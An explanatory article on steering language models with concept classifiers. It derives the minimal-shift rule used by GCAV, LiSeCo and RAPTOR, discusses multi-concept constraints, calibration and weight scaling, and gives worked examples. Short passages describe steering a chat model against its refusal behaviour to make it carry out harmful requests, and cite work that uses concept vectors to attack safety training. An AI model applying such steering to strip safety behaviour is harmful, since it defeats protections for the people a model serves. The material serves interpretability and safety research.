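# Setting steering strength and layers from a concept classifier's probabilities

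## Steering a language model with a concept classifier

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. Usually, an operator chooses a direction that represents a concept, such as toxicity, positive sentiment or refusal, and adds a vector along that direction to the state as the model generates text. Some methods get the direction from a concept classifier, a small model that computes from the internal state the probability that the concept is present. The operator can also use this probability to set how far to move the state, and the classifier's accuracy to choose which layers to steer.

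### Activations and the running sum

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers, and each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers at every layer. An activation is one token's vector at one layer. The model uses the last token's final activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

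Layers add to the activation and do not overwrite it. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step as

h(next) = h + a + m,

where h is the activation that enters the layer, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the feed-forward network. The activation after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have put on top of it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes steering easy to do: a vector that an operator adds after layer 12 enters the sum in the same way as a layer's own contribution, and every later layer computes from the altered total.

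The sum also tends to get longer. In an untrained model, each part normalises its input first, so the contributions all have about the same expected size and the total grows as they accumulate. Training could change that, but Csordás and colleagues found rapid growth in the trained Llama 3.1 70B.

### From contrasting prompts to a concept vector

To train a toxicity classifier, a researcher needs labelled activations. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) get them from pairs of contrasting prompts, one with a prefix that leads the model towards toxic text and one with a prefix that leads it towards harmless text. Their method, GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vectors), can use as few as 100 pairs. The researcher runs each prompt, records the activation after every layer, and labels it 1 if the prompt had the toxic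 prefix and 0 otherwise. Many studies record only the last token's activation, because only the last token can attend to the whole input.

GCAV has two versions, which differ in their labels. GCAV-Input labels each prompt by the side it was meant to represent. GCAV-Output does the same but first drops the prompts whose replies did not turn out as intended, so its labels match what the model wrote as well as what the prompt called for.

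At each layer the researcher then fits a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. The classifier's score for an activation h is the logit,

g(h) = w·h + b,

and the probability of the concept is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is the same as g = log(p/(1−p)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, 2.2 to 0.9, and 9.2 to 0.9999. A model with 32 layers gets 32 separate classifiers.

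The concept vector is the weights divided by their length, v = w/‖w‖. Moving an activation a distance α along it gives

g(h + αv) = g(h) + α‖w‖,

so the logit changes in a straight line. No other direction raises it as fast, because a step at right angles to v leaves the logit exactly where it was and any slanted step wastes part of its length. Dividing by ‖w‖ makes α a distance in the activation's own units. This signed distance is the steering strength: positive values add the concept and negative values remove it.

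The geometry above describes only the classifier, so whether the model's later layers respond to the same direction has to be tested. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode human concepts as directions in activation space, gives a reason to expect that they do. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak version (some concepts are approximately directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are), and considers the strong version almost certainly false for today's standard architecture. Reported classifier accuracies are consistent with the weak version. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) found that linear classifiers reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 86.6% at the best layer across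 six models and six datasets.

Classifiers with different directions can be equally accurate, though. Activations have thousands of coordinates and the training set may have only a few hundred examples, so some plane often separates the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, because the training loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights and tune it on validation data. To measure how much the direction depends on the sample, they refitted the classifier twenty times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). The median across their settings was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one. The penalty also affects ‖w‖, and therefore how much one unit of steering changes the logit.

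A steering direction can be stable and still capture the wrong concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. Their baseline steering vector, which was a difference between averages rather than a classifier's weights, was nearly parallel to the topic direction (cosine 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. Logistic regression can have the same fault, because if the toxic prompts are mostly about politics, politics helps to classify them.

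### Steering with a fixed coefficient

The simplest way to use a concept vector v is to add the same multiple of it to the activation h every time, h′ = h + cv, where c is fixed. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the standard method in many studies, does this. In Braun's setup, one question offers ten dollars now or a hundred after a week. The model processes the question once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations over 250 such questions, and the operator adds it after layer 13 at every step of generation.

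Researchers choose the coefficient by trial and error. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tested every layer at −1 and +1, then took a window of nine layers around the best one and tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so the result for one model does not carry over to another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that systematic guidance on choosing coefficients is still limited.

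One value of c cannot suit all inputs, because their starting logits differ. Suppose the aim is to bring a toxicity classifier's probability below one half. If the classifier has ‖w‖ = 0.5 and the operator always moves activations by −8, every logit falls by 4.

| Starting logit (probability) | Logit after the fixed move (probability) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.73) | −3 (0.05) | moved much further than necessary |
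| 6 (0.998) | 2 (0.88) | still toxic by the classifier's measure |
| −5 (0.007) | −9 (0.0001) | moved for nothing |

Zhang and colleagues abandoned a preset weight for this reason, and Cheng and Amo Alonso object that fixed-size methods never check whether the goal is already met. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) similarly criticizes uniform steering for assuming that every input comes from the group that needs changing.

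It is less clear how much of steering's unreliability comes from badly chosen strength. Braun lists this as one of several hypotheses. Tan and colleagues (2024), whose experiments the thesis builds on, found that for a significant share of inputs the vector pushed behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. Making the push larger or smaller does not fix these cases, because the vector's direction itself is wrong.

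The same coefficient also produces a different relative change at different layers, because activation length varies with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, across the layers it analysed, activation length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. A vector one fifth as long as an early activation in GPT-2 small is less than one twentieth as long as a late one. Vu and Nguyen's *Angular Steering* (2025) gives this sensitivity as a reason to rotate activations instead of adding to them. Activation length can also vary between inputs at a single layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that lengths are generally fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more spread out at most layers of Gemma models.

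The length problem is easy to fix. Raj reports each steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, and Xenos and colleagues scale the added vector to the length of each token's activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected coordinates by a factor, so the change grows with the activation. The main argument for letting a toxicity classifier set the strength is that it measures how toxic the input already is, which an activation's length does not.

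### Two choices and how to judge them

Steering with a concept classifier requires choosing how far to move each activation and at which layers. The methods in this family compute the shortest move that brings the classifier's probability to a chosen value, and some skip layers where the classifier is inaccurate.

Steering achieves classifier success when it reaches that probability, and behavioural success when the generated text shows the intended change. Because the logit is linear in α, steering always achieves classifier success when the operator applies the computed move. Gao and colleagues report a classifier success rate of 1.000 in all eight combinations of dataset and direction that they list, but the rate would be the same if the concept vector had no effect on the text, so they judged the text separately.

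Testing whether steering changes a model's behaviour requires scoring the text it generates. Zhang and colleagues measure toxicity with Perspective API, a public rating service. Cheng and Amo Alonso use a neural toxicity classifier and count a text as toxic when its score exceeds 0.5. The same classifier also labelled the training data for their layer classifiers, so any errors in how it scores toxicity could affect the steering and then be counted as success in the evaluation.

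A steered model can also hit its target by producing nonsense, so studies measure coherence, meaning whether the text stays fluent, relevant and free of repetition. They usually estimate fluency with perplexity. A scoring model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text. Cheng and Amo Alonso use a scoring model from a different family than the steered model, because there is evidence that models give better scores to their own output.

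One of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows why toxicity alone is a poor guide. On the most toxic prompts, a rival method that edits the model's output probabilities had the lowest toxicity, 0.21 against 0.41 for the unmodified Llama 2 7B. But its replies were often things like "What?" and "Me too", and its perplexity was 174, against 6 for the unmodified model. The researchers left it out of the comparison. Low perplexity is also weak evidence of coherence unless someone checks for repetition and relevance, because a text that keeps repeating one phrase is highly predictable and can have very low perplexity.

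When the concept is safety, another outcome is attack strength, the extent to which a model steered against refusal carries out harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse these requests, but a person with access to the activations can steer against that refusal. Attack strength is behavioural success from the attacker's point of view. Coherence still matters because a garbled reply is useless to the attacker, even though it isn't a refusal.

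### Origins

Concept vectors began as a tool for explaining image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, named it a concept activation vector, and measured how moving the activations slightly along it changed the network's score for "zebra". Because even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results.

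Researchers later steered language models with a strength computed from the classifier. In April 2024, Zhihao Xu and colleagues used concept activation vectors to attack safety training in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. Gao and colleagues cite that paper and GCAV for the closed-form rule, a formula that gives the strength without a search. LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) followed in May 2024 and reached essentially the same formula from control theory. It treats the layers as steps along a trajectory and adds the smallest vector that keeps each step inside an allowed region. GCAV, which shares a co-author with the April 2024 paper, appeared in January 2025 and applied the rule to toxicity, sentiment, topic and style.

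## The smallest shift that reaches a target probability

Suppose the toxicity classifier at one layer gives an activation h a probability of 0.953, and the operator wants that probability at 0.01 or lower. Many steering strengths would do. GCAV and LiSeCo both pick the smallest one, on the assumption that a smaller shift disturbs the text less. For removing a concept, the problem is

minimise |α| subject to sigmoid(w·(h + αv) + b) ≤ p0,

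where α is the steering strength, p0 is the target probability, and the sigmoid is the function that turns a logit into a probability. A few lines of algebra solve it, so the operator needs no search while the model runs.

### From a probability to a distance

The sigmoid drops out at once. It rises everywhere, so the probability is at most p0 exactly when the logit is at most

g0 = log(p0/(1 − p0)).

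Moving the activation by α along v changes the logit by α‖w‖, which makes the constraint linear in α:

g(h) + α‖w‖ ≤ g0, or equivalently α ≤ (g0 − g(h))/‖w‖.

If the logit is already at or below g0, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so α = 0 satisfies the constraint and the activation can stay where it is. If the logit is above g0, the right-hand side is negative, and the permitted value nearest to zero is the bound itself. The minimal-shift rule for removing a concept is therefore

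α = (g0 − b − w·h)/‖w‖ if the probability exceeds p0, and α = 0 otherwise.

To add a concept, such as positive sentiment, the operator asks for a probability of at least p0. The formula stays the same, but it now applies when the probability is below p0 and gives a positive α. Zhang and colleagues multiply the formula by an on–off factor in both cases. Gao and colleagues get the same result with min(0, ·) for removal and max(0, ·) for addition.

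No other direction gets there sooner. A shift δ in any direction changes the logit by w·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large that change can be:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖‖δ‖,

with equality only when δ is parallel to w. A shift that lowers the logit by g(h) − g0 must therefore have a length of at least (g(h) − g0)/‖w‖, which is exactly the length that the rule uses. That makes it the shortest of all possible shifts, and no other shift of the same length works.

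The activations whose logit equals g0 form a flat surface perpendicular to w. The rule shifts each activation that needs to move to the nearest point on that surface. This sets its coordinate along v to (g0 − b)/‖w‖ and leaves its components perpendicular to v unchanged. Because all the moved activations now have the same coordinate along v, they no longer differ in toxicity as this classifier measures it.

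The result holds only if nothing alters the activation afterwards, for example by restoring its original length. With b = 1 and a target probability of 0.01 (a logit of −4.6), the shift brings w·h to −5.6. If the shift made the activation a ninth longer, restoring the length multiplies every coordinate by 0.9. This raises w·h to about −5.04, the logit to −4.04 and the probability to 0.017. *DIAL* (2026) trains an adapter to predict a new classifier direction and threshold for each token. It blends the shortest shift with a version that keeps the original length, but only the pure shortest shift is certain to end on the right side of the threshold.

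### Worked strengths

The table gives the steering strength for a toxicity classifier with ‖w‖ = 0.5. Targets of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001 correspond to logits of 0, −4.6 and −9.2.

| Starting logit (probability) | Target 0.5 | Target 0.01 | Target 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.998) | −12 | −21.2 | −30.4 |
| 3 (0.953) | −6 | −15.2 | −24.4 |
| −1 (0.27) | 0 | −7.2 | −16.4 |
| −5 (0.007) | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |

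To reach the target of 0.01, the logit of the activation at 3 has to fall by 7.6. Each unit of distance lowers the logit by 0.5, so the shift is 15.2 units. The activation at logit −1 requires a shift less than half as long. The input at logit 6, which a fixed coefficient of −8 left on the toxic side, moves by −12 for a target of one half. The distances also depend on ‖w‖, so a classifier with the same direction but twice the weight norm would halve every distance in the table.

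The smallest shift is often zero, even with extreme targets. Gao and colleagues set the target probability to 0.9999 when steering towards a concept and 0.0001 when steering away from it. Across their eight combinations of dataset and direction, 54% to 83% of layer-prompt pairs needed a shift, and the rest already met the target.

The same number, p0, determines both whether an activation moves and where it ends up. With a target of 0.01, an activation at probability 0.2 still moves, although the classifier rates it as more likely harmless than toxic. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, separate the two decisions. They steer towards honesty and compassion, and move only tokens on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where the probability is one half. One of their methods moves such a token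 to the average position of the honest training examples along v, plus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation.

That leaves more tokens alone but creates a jump. A token just below the boundary moves all the way to the chosen point, while one just above it doesn't move. The other method avoids the jump by reflecting the token across the boundary, so tokens close to the boundary hardly move. For example, a logit of −2.2 becomes 2.2, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. When the first method moves a token, it still makes the smallest shift that reaches a fixed probability, because it moves the token along the classifier's weights to a fixed logit. With reflection, the final probability depends on the starting one, so a token classified as slightly dishonest becomes only slightly honest.

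### The cost of another direction

An operator may prefer a concept vector that did not come from the classifier. The usual alternative is the difference of class means, the average toxic activation minus the average harmless one, which is essentially the vector that Contrastive Activation Addition uses. The classifier can still set the distance. For a unit vector u at an angle θ to w, a step of α changes the logit by α(w·u) = α‖w‖cos θ, so the required strength is

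α = (g0 − g(h))/(w·u) = (g0 − g(h))/(‖w‖cos θ).

The distance therefore grows by a factor of 1/cos θ. It increases by 25% at a cosine of 0.8 and quadruples at 0.25, where the shift of 15.2 in the example becomes 60.8.

If w·u is zero, moving along u doesn't change the logit, and the formula divides by zero. If w·u is negative, the formula still gives an answer, but lowering the toxicity score would mean adding the toxicity vector, because that vector points in a direction the classifier scores as less toxic. Gao and colleagues skip any layer where w·v ≤ 0. When v = w/‖w‖, w·v is always positive because it equals ‖w‖.

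The angle between the two directions depends on how the activations spread within each class. Suppose toxic and harmless activations differ on average by 1 in one coordinate, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and by 3 in a second, where the standard deviation is 10. The difference of means is (1, 3), which points mostly along the second coordinate. A good classifier mostly ignores that coordinate because a difference of 3 is small compared with a standard deviation of 10. If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights proportional to (1, 0.03). The cosine between the two directions is 0.34, so reaching the target along the difference of means takes a shift 2.9 times as long as one along the classifier's weights.

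Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared classifier directions with the difference of means in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a family of directions that runs from the variance-adjusted classifier to the plain difference of means, rather than training logistic regressions, and added a term to keep the calculation stable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The classifier direction's cosine with the difference of means was 0.25 to 0.46, so reaching a fixed logit target along the difference of means takes a shift 2.2 to 4 times as long as along the classifier direction.

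Herbster and colleagues found much closer agreement, with their logistic-regression direction near the difference of means at every layer for both honesty and compassion. They averaged each activation over a whole response, while Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token of a text. Averaging may remove some of the variation that tilts a classifier away from the difference of means, but this is only a guess, because the concepts and models also differ. The cosine between the two directions is quick to compute, so an operator should not assume its value.

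The difference of means may still be a reasonable direction even though it requires a longer shift. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows only that w is the shortest way to change the classifier's score. Real activations with higher scores do not usually differ from the others along w. In the example, multiplying the weights (1, 0.03) by the variances (1, 100) gives (1, 3), which is the difference of means. Within a class, activations that score higher tend to lie further in that direction, because the noisy coordinate varies with the score even though the classifier gives it little weight. A shift along w raises the score without the changes that normally accompany a higher score.

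Sadeghi and Becker found that the choice of direction can affect the model's output. They compared directions that had equal side effects, measured by the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the direction at the classifier end changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment in the same main experiment, the best classifier direction steered about as well as the difference of means. So the shortest shift that reaches the classifier's target can change behaviour less than another shift with the same side effects, and 1/cos θ measures only how much longer a shift in another direction must be to reach that target.

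Classifier weights can also have the wrong length for a steering vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, illustrate a case where a trained classifier's vector has nearly the ideal direction but is far too short, so adding it unchanged to the activation would have a weak effect. The minimal-shift rule avoids this problem by normalising w and computing the distance separately.

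### Several concepts at once

Suppose now that the operator wants a reply that is both positive and formal. Each concept has its own classifier and its own vector, and the vectors are rarely at right angles, so a shift for one concept also changes the other's logit. With strengths α1 and α2 along v1 and v2, the first logit changes by

‖w1‖(α1 + α2 cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the vectors, and the second changes by ‖w2‖(α1 cos φ + α2).

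Let both weight vectors have length 1, let the cosine be 0.5, and let each logit need a rise of 2. An operator who applies the single-concept rule to each would choose 2 and 2. Each logit then rises by 2 from its own shift and by another 1 from the other concept's shift, for a total of 3. The joint problem takes the overlap into account:

α1 + 0.5α2 ≥ 2 and 0.5α1 + α2 ≥ 2.

The smallest solution is α1 = α2 = 4/3. Each logit gets 4/3 from its own shift and 2/3 from the other, for a total of 2. The strengths add up to about 2.67, compared with 4 if the shifts were set separately.

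Overlapping vectors need larger strengths when one logit must rise and the other must fall. Suppose the same two vectors must raise the first logit by 2 and lower the second by 2. Separate shifts of 2 and −2 partly cancel and produce only half of each change. The joint solution is 4 and −4, three times the strengths needed to raise both logits by 2. In general, the required strength is 2/(1 + cos φ) when both logits must move by 2 in the same direction and 2/(1 − cos φ) when they must move in opposite directions. At a cosine of 0.9, these are about 1.05 and 20.

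Applying the single-concept rule to each concept in turn does not fix this. In the conflicting case, a first shift of 2 brings the first logit to its target but also raises the second by 1. The second logit now has to fall by 3, and the required shift of −3 along v2 lowers the first logit by 1.5, leaving it below its target.

Zhang and colleagues solve for all the strengths together, minimising the sum of their absolute values. They can add and remove any number of concepts, each with its own target probability as a constraint. Taking logits makes each constraint linear, as with a single concept. The problem has one unknown per concept, so it stays small however large the model is. They solve it with SLSQP, a general-purpose numerical solver in SciPy. They used the method to control sentiment, formality and the topic of sport in the same text.

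A solver is needed because the operator does not know in advance which constraints matter. If the second logit in the example had to rise by only 1, a shift of 2 along v1 would already achieve that, and α2 would be zero. If every logit had to equal a given value exactly, the shortest combined shift would again have a formula. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a result of this kind for LoReFT, which learns to edit activations along a small set of perpendicular directions. They show that its edit is the shortest one that gives the activation the prescribed coordinates in those directions. Their own method handles one concept at a time, and they leave joint constraints to future work.

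GCAV's objective is the sum of the individual shifts' lengths, which can be greater than the length of the combined shift. For example, two perpendicular shifts of lengths 3 and 4 have a sum of 7, but together they move the activation by only 5. With a single concept, the sum and the combined length are equal.

### LiSeCo's derivation from control theory

Cheng and Amo Alonso arrive at the single-concept rule from a larger problem that covers all the steered layers together. Control theory deals with systems that evolve in steps and with the inputs that keep them within limits. In LiSeCo, the state is the activation h(t) after layer t, and the input is a shift θ(t) that the operator adds there. The problem is to

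minimise the sum of ‖θ(t)‖² over the steered layers,

subject to two conditions. At each steered layer, the classifier's probability for h(t) + θ(t) must lie between a lower and an upper bound. And each layer has to compute its output from the shifted activation that it receives, so a shift at layer 12 changes the starting point at layer 13.

This second condition makes the problem hard, but it could also make a joint solution better. Suppose two successive layers have the same classifier, with ‖w‖ = 0.5, and shifts carry over unchanged from one to the next. The activation is exactly at its target at the first layer, but the second layer would push the logit 6 above the target. Choosing shifts one layer at a time would leave the first layer unchanged and move the activation by 6/0.5 = 12 at the second, giving a squared shift of 12² = 144. Planning for both layers together would move it by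 6 at each, and the squared shifts would sum to 36 + 36 = 72.

The standard way to account for later layers when choosing each shift is dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backwards. Cheng and Amo Alonso reject it for language models because the layers are too complex for the optimum to have a formula, and a numerical search could settle on a suboptimal solution. The search would also have to pass gradients back through the model for every token. They therefore ignore how the layers affect one another and look for the shortest shift at each layer separately. They argue that losing optimality matters little, because the term they minimize serves only to keep the activations close to the originals, and the bounds still hold at every steered layer. That seems fair, though "minimal" then describes each shift on its own and not the total change to the model's computation.

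The one-layer problem then yields to the usual conditions for an optimum under constraints. Where a bound is violated, the best shift must be a multiple of w and must end exactly on that bound. Where neither bound is violated, the best shift is zero. With c for the violated bound, and with the classifier's constant b left out as in the paper, the result is

θ = [log(c/(1 − c)) − w·h] w/‖w‖².

One factor of ‖w‖ turns w into the unit vector v and the other converts the logit gap into a distance, so this is GCAV's formula in different notation. LiSeCo adds the second bound. If an operator keeps the probability of toxicity between 0.01 and 0.05, for example, an activation at logit 3 moves by −11.9, to the nearer edge of the range at 0.05. MERA, a 2025 method for reducing model errors, also computes a strength for each token in closed form.

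Cheng and Amo Alonso also solve the reverse problem, finding the shift that gives the lowest toxicity score when its length is capped. The best shift always uses the full length along the classifier's direction, wherever the activation starts, which is the same as steering with a fixed coefficient. A fixed coefficient therefore gives the largest change in score for a given distance, while the minimal-shift rule reaches a given score over the shortest distance.

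The paper describes LiSeCo as control with a guarantee, in contrast to steering that only nudges. The guarantee is only that, after the shift, each steered layer's classifier assigns the activation a permitted probability. In tests with target ranges from near 0 to near 1, the probabilities fell inside the ranges for every model and task, as the algebra requires.

Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which the guarantee would also hold for the generated text. The classifier's output would have to equal the toxicity score of the text that the rest of the model goes on to produce, at every possible activation, including ones that no prompt causes. A logistic regression on one layer can't reproduce all the later layers and an external toxicity scorer that precisely. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold, and in their experiments even the most extreme targets did not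 remove all toxic text.

### Why nonlinear classifiers lose the formula

The derivation assumes that the logit changes linearly with the activation. The sigmoid is nonlinear, but the derivation still works because the sigmoid comes last and the operator can invert it. Cheng and Amo Alonso's theorem allows any strictly increasing or decreasing function in its place. The derivation no longer applies when the score inside the sigmoid is a nonlinear function of the activation, as it is in a small neural network.

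*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives the same shortest shift for vision-language models using the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A linear score has the gradient w everywhere, so calculating the shift from the gradient at the starting point is exact at any distance, but for a curved score this calculation gives only a local estimate.

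Even mild curvature can ruin the estimate. Let an activation start at logit 3 with a slope of 0.5, as before, but let the logit after a move of α be

3 + 0.5α + 0.02α².

The formula still gives −15.2 for a target of 0.01, but at that point the curved term has added 4.6 back to the logit, leaving it at about 0.02, a probability of 0.505. Along this line the logit never falls below −0.125, a probability of 0.47, so no strength reaches the target. The operator would have to recompute the gradient after each small step and follow a curved path, which might not end at the nearest point that reaches the target. The operator also couldn't store a single concept vector, because the best direction differs between activations.

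Gao and colleagues left xRFM, a nonlinear classifier, out of their comparison of steering methods because it does not support the closed-form strength. It was no more accurate than their logistic regression, with a best-layer average of 86.4% against 86.6%.

Some curved constraints do have a formula for the steering strength. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits how far the steered activation may lie from the centre of the activations that show the desired behaviour. Along a straight line, the squared distance to a point is a quadratic function of the strength α, so the quadratic formula gives the strengths at which the activation crosses the limit. The method uses the largest strength the limit allows, whereas the minimal-shift rule uses the smallest strength at which the classifier's probability reaches the target.

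## What the target probability means and how to set it

The minimal-shift rule leaves the operator one number to choose, the target probability p0. Choosing it without trial and error requires that the probability measure something the operator cares about and that a given value mean roughly the same thing from one classifier to the next, and both conditions are doubtful. A toxicity probability of 0.01 does seem easier to interpret than a fixed coefficient of −8, whose effect nobody can tell before trying it. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their bounds as interpretable scores that an operator sets directly.

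### What the probability refers to

A logistic regression estimates how likely an activation is to carry a certain label in the training data. In GCAV-Input, the label records which prefix the prompt had. A probability of 0.9 therefore means that about nine in ten activations with this score should come from prompts with the toxic prefix. Zhang and colleagues define the same quantity as the probability that the model's output is related to the concept, which is a different event. If a chat model replies politely to a toxic prompt, the activation belongs to the toxic class even though the output is harmless.

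GCAV-Output filters the prompts by their replies, keeping only toxic prompts with toxic replies and harmless prompts with harmless ones. A classifier that detects only the prompt's wording therefore scores as well on these data as one that detects the coming reply, because the filter removes the mismatched cases that could distinguish them. The results for the two versions are mixed. On the most toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues report that GCAV-Output cut the average toxicity of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.18 to 0.09, and GCAV-Input cut it to 0.12. On the base model, which has no chat training, GCAV-Input did better, cutting toxicity from 0.41 to 0.35, while GCAV-Output cut it to 0.40.

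LiSeCo's probabilities instead estimate the score that an external toxicity classifier would give the text the model has just read. During generation, that text includes what the model has written so far, but not what it has yet to write. To train the layer classifiers, Cheng and Amo Alonso ran each model on 30,000 comments from a public dataset, scored every comment with the external classifier, and fitted the layer classifiers to predict that score from the last token's activation. They used scores rather than yes-or-no labels because they wanted the probabilities to match the external classifier's.

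The mix of training examples also affects the classifier's probability. GCAV uses matched pairs, and LiSeCo's toxicity data contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so both start from even odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. If only 1 in 100 real inputs is toxic, correcting for that divides the odds by 99, which gives a probability of about 0.08.

The score may also reflect something that only correlates with the label, such as the prompt's topic. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason why classifier weights can make poor steering directions. In the paper's small tests, steering along the weights of a classifier that predicts whether an answer will be correct did not consistently change the success rate.

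A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 1% of the activations it scores at 0.01 have the toxic label. Researchers can check this only on natural activations, which the model produces without steering. Steering gives an activation from a toxic prompt the logit of a harmless one but leaves its components orthogonal to v unchanged, and the training data contain no labelled examples of that combination. The steered activation scores 0.01 because the shift was calculated to produce that score, so the score doesn't estimate how often such activations lead to toxic text.

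### One target, many shifts

Two classifiers can agree on every label and still turn the same target into very different shifts. Multiply w and b by a positive factor c. Every logit grows by that factor and keeps its sign, so the decision boundary and the accuracy stay exactly the same. The steering strength becomes

α = (g0 − c·g(h))/(c‖w‖) = −g(h)/‖w‖ + g0/(c‖w‖).

The first term moves the activation to the boundary and does not depend on c. The second term determines how far past the boundary the activation goes, and it shrinks as c grows. The table applies this to the activation with logit 3 and a classifier with ‖w‖ = 0.5 before rescaling.

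| c | Starting logit (probability) | Target 0.5 | Target 0.01 | Target 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (0.82) | −6 | −24.4 | −42.8 |
| 1 | 3 (0.953) | −6 | −15.2 | −24.4 |
| 2 | 6 (0.998) | −6 | −10.6 | −15.2 |
| 10 | 30 (almost 1) | −6 | −6.9 | −7.8 |

For a target of 0.0001, the shift falls from 24.4 to 15.2 when the weights double and to 7.8 when they grow tenfold. Halving the weights has as much effect as making the target a hundred times stricter, because a target of 0.01 then requires the same shift that 0.0001 did before. Only the shift for a target of one half doesn't change with the size of the weights, because the logit of one half is zero.

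Rescaling also changes which activations move. An activation at logit −5 does not meet a target of 0.0001, so it moves by −8.4. After doubling, its logit is −10, which already meets the target, so it does not move.

Choosing p0 sets a margin beyond the boundary, of length |g0|/‖w‖, which is the same for every input at that layer. The rule adjusts the steering distance for each input, but the operator still has to tune the margin like any other steering strength.

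The dependence on ‖w‖ does let one target serve layers whose activations differ in length, which one coefficient can't do. Suppose activations at one layer are four times as long as at another, with the two classes arranged in the same way. The classifier then needs weights only a quarter as long to give the same probabilities, so the same target produces shifts four times as long. This relies on training the classifiers to a comparable level of confidence at every layer, but with activations from language models, there is often nothing to stop a classifier from becoming ever more confident during training.

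### Separable classes and RAPTOR's penalty

When the two classes overlap, the training data determine the scale of the weights. Longer weights make all the probabilities more extreme, which reduces the loss on correctly classified examples and increases it on misclassified ones. At some length, the two effects balance. If a plane separates the classes perfectly, it misclassifies no examples, so lengthening its weights always reduces the loss. A correctly classified example at logit 3 contributes log(1 + e^(−3)) = 0.049 to the loss, and doubling the weights reduces that to 0.0025.

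The length of the weights then depends on the penalty or, without one, on when the solver stops. As the weights grow without bound, the margin shrinks to zero and every target moves the activation to the same place. With an unpenalised classifier, a target of 0.0001 may therefore steer the activation little further than a target of 0.5.

Gao and colleagues checked how often this happens on six datasets, at 28 layers each. They trained linear support vector machines, which look for a separating plane, with so little regularisation that fitting the training labels took priority. They found a plane with no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, to all 28 for sarcastic headlines. They call the test a diagnostic rather than a certificate because the solver did not always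 converge. This matters mostly for the other 16 combinations, because a plane with no training errors proves separation even if the solver did not converge.

Their own classifier, RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probes), adds a ridge penalty to the average training loss:

average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖².

RAPTOR first standardises each coordinate of the activations, which stops the few with the largest variance from dominating the choice of λ. It then tries 100 values of λ spanning a factor of a million and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. Finally, it refits on the training and validation data together and converts the weights back to the activations' original units.

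Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy makes ‖w‖ finite but doesn't give the target probability a fixed meaning, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Two penalties tie if their classifiers label the validation examples identically, even if one classifier's weights are several times as long as the other's. RAPTOR searches from the strongest penalty to the weakest and switches only when accuracy strictly improves, so it chooses the strongest of any tied penalties. This favours short weights, which produce large shifts. Choosing the weakest tied penalty would give the same validation accuracy but smaller shifts for the same p0.

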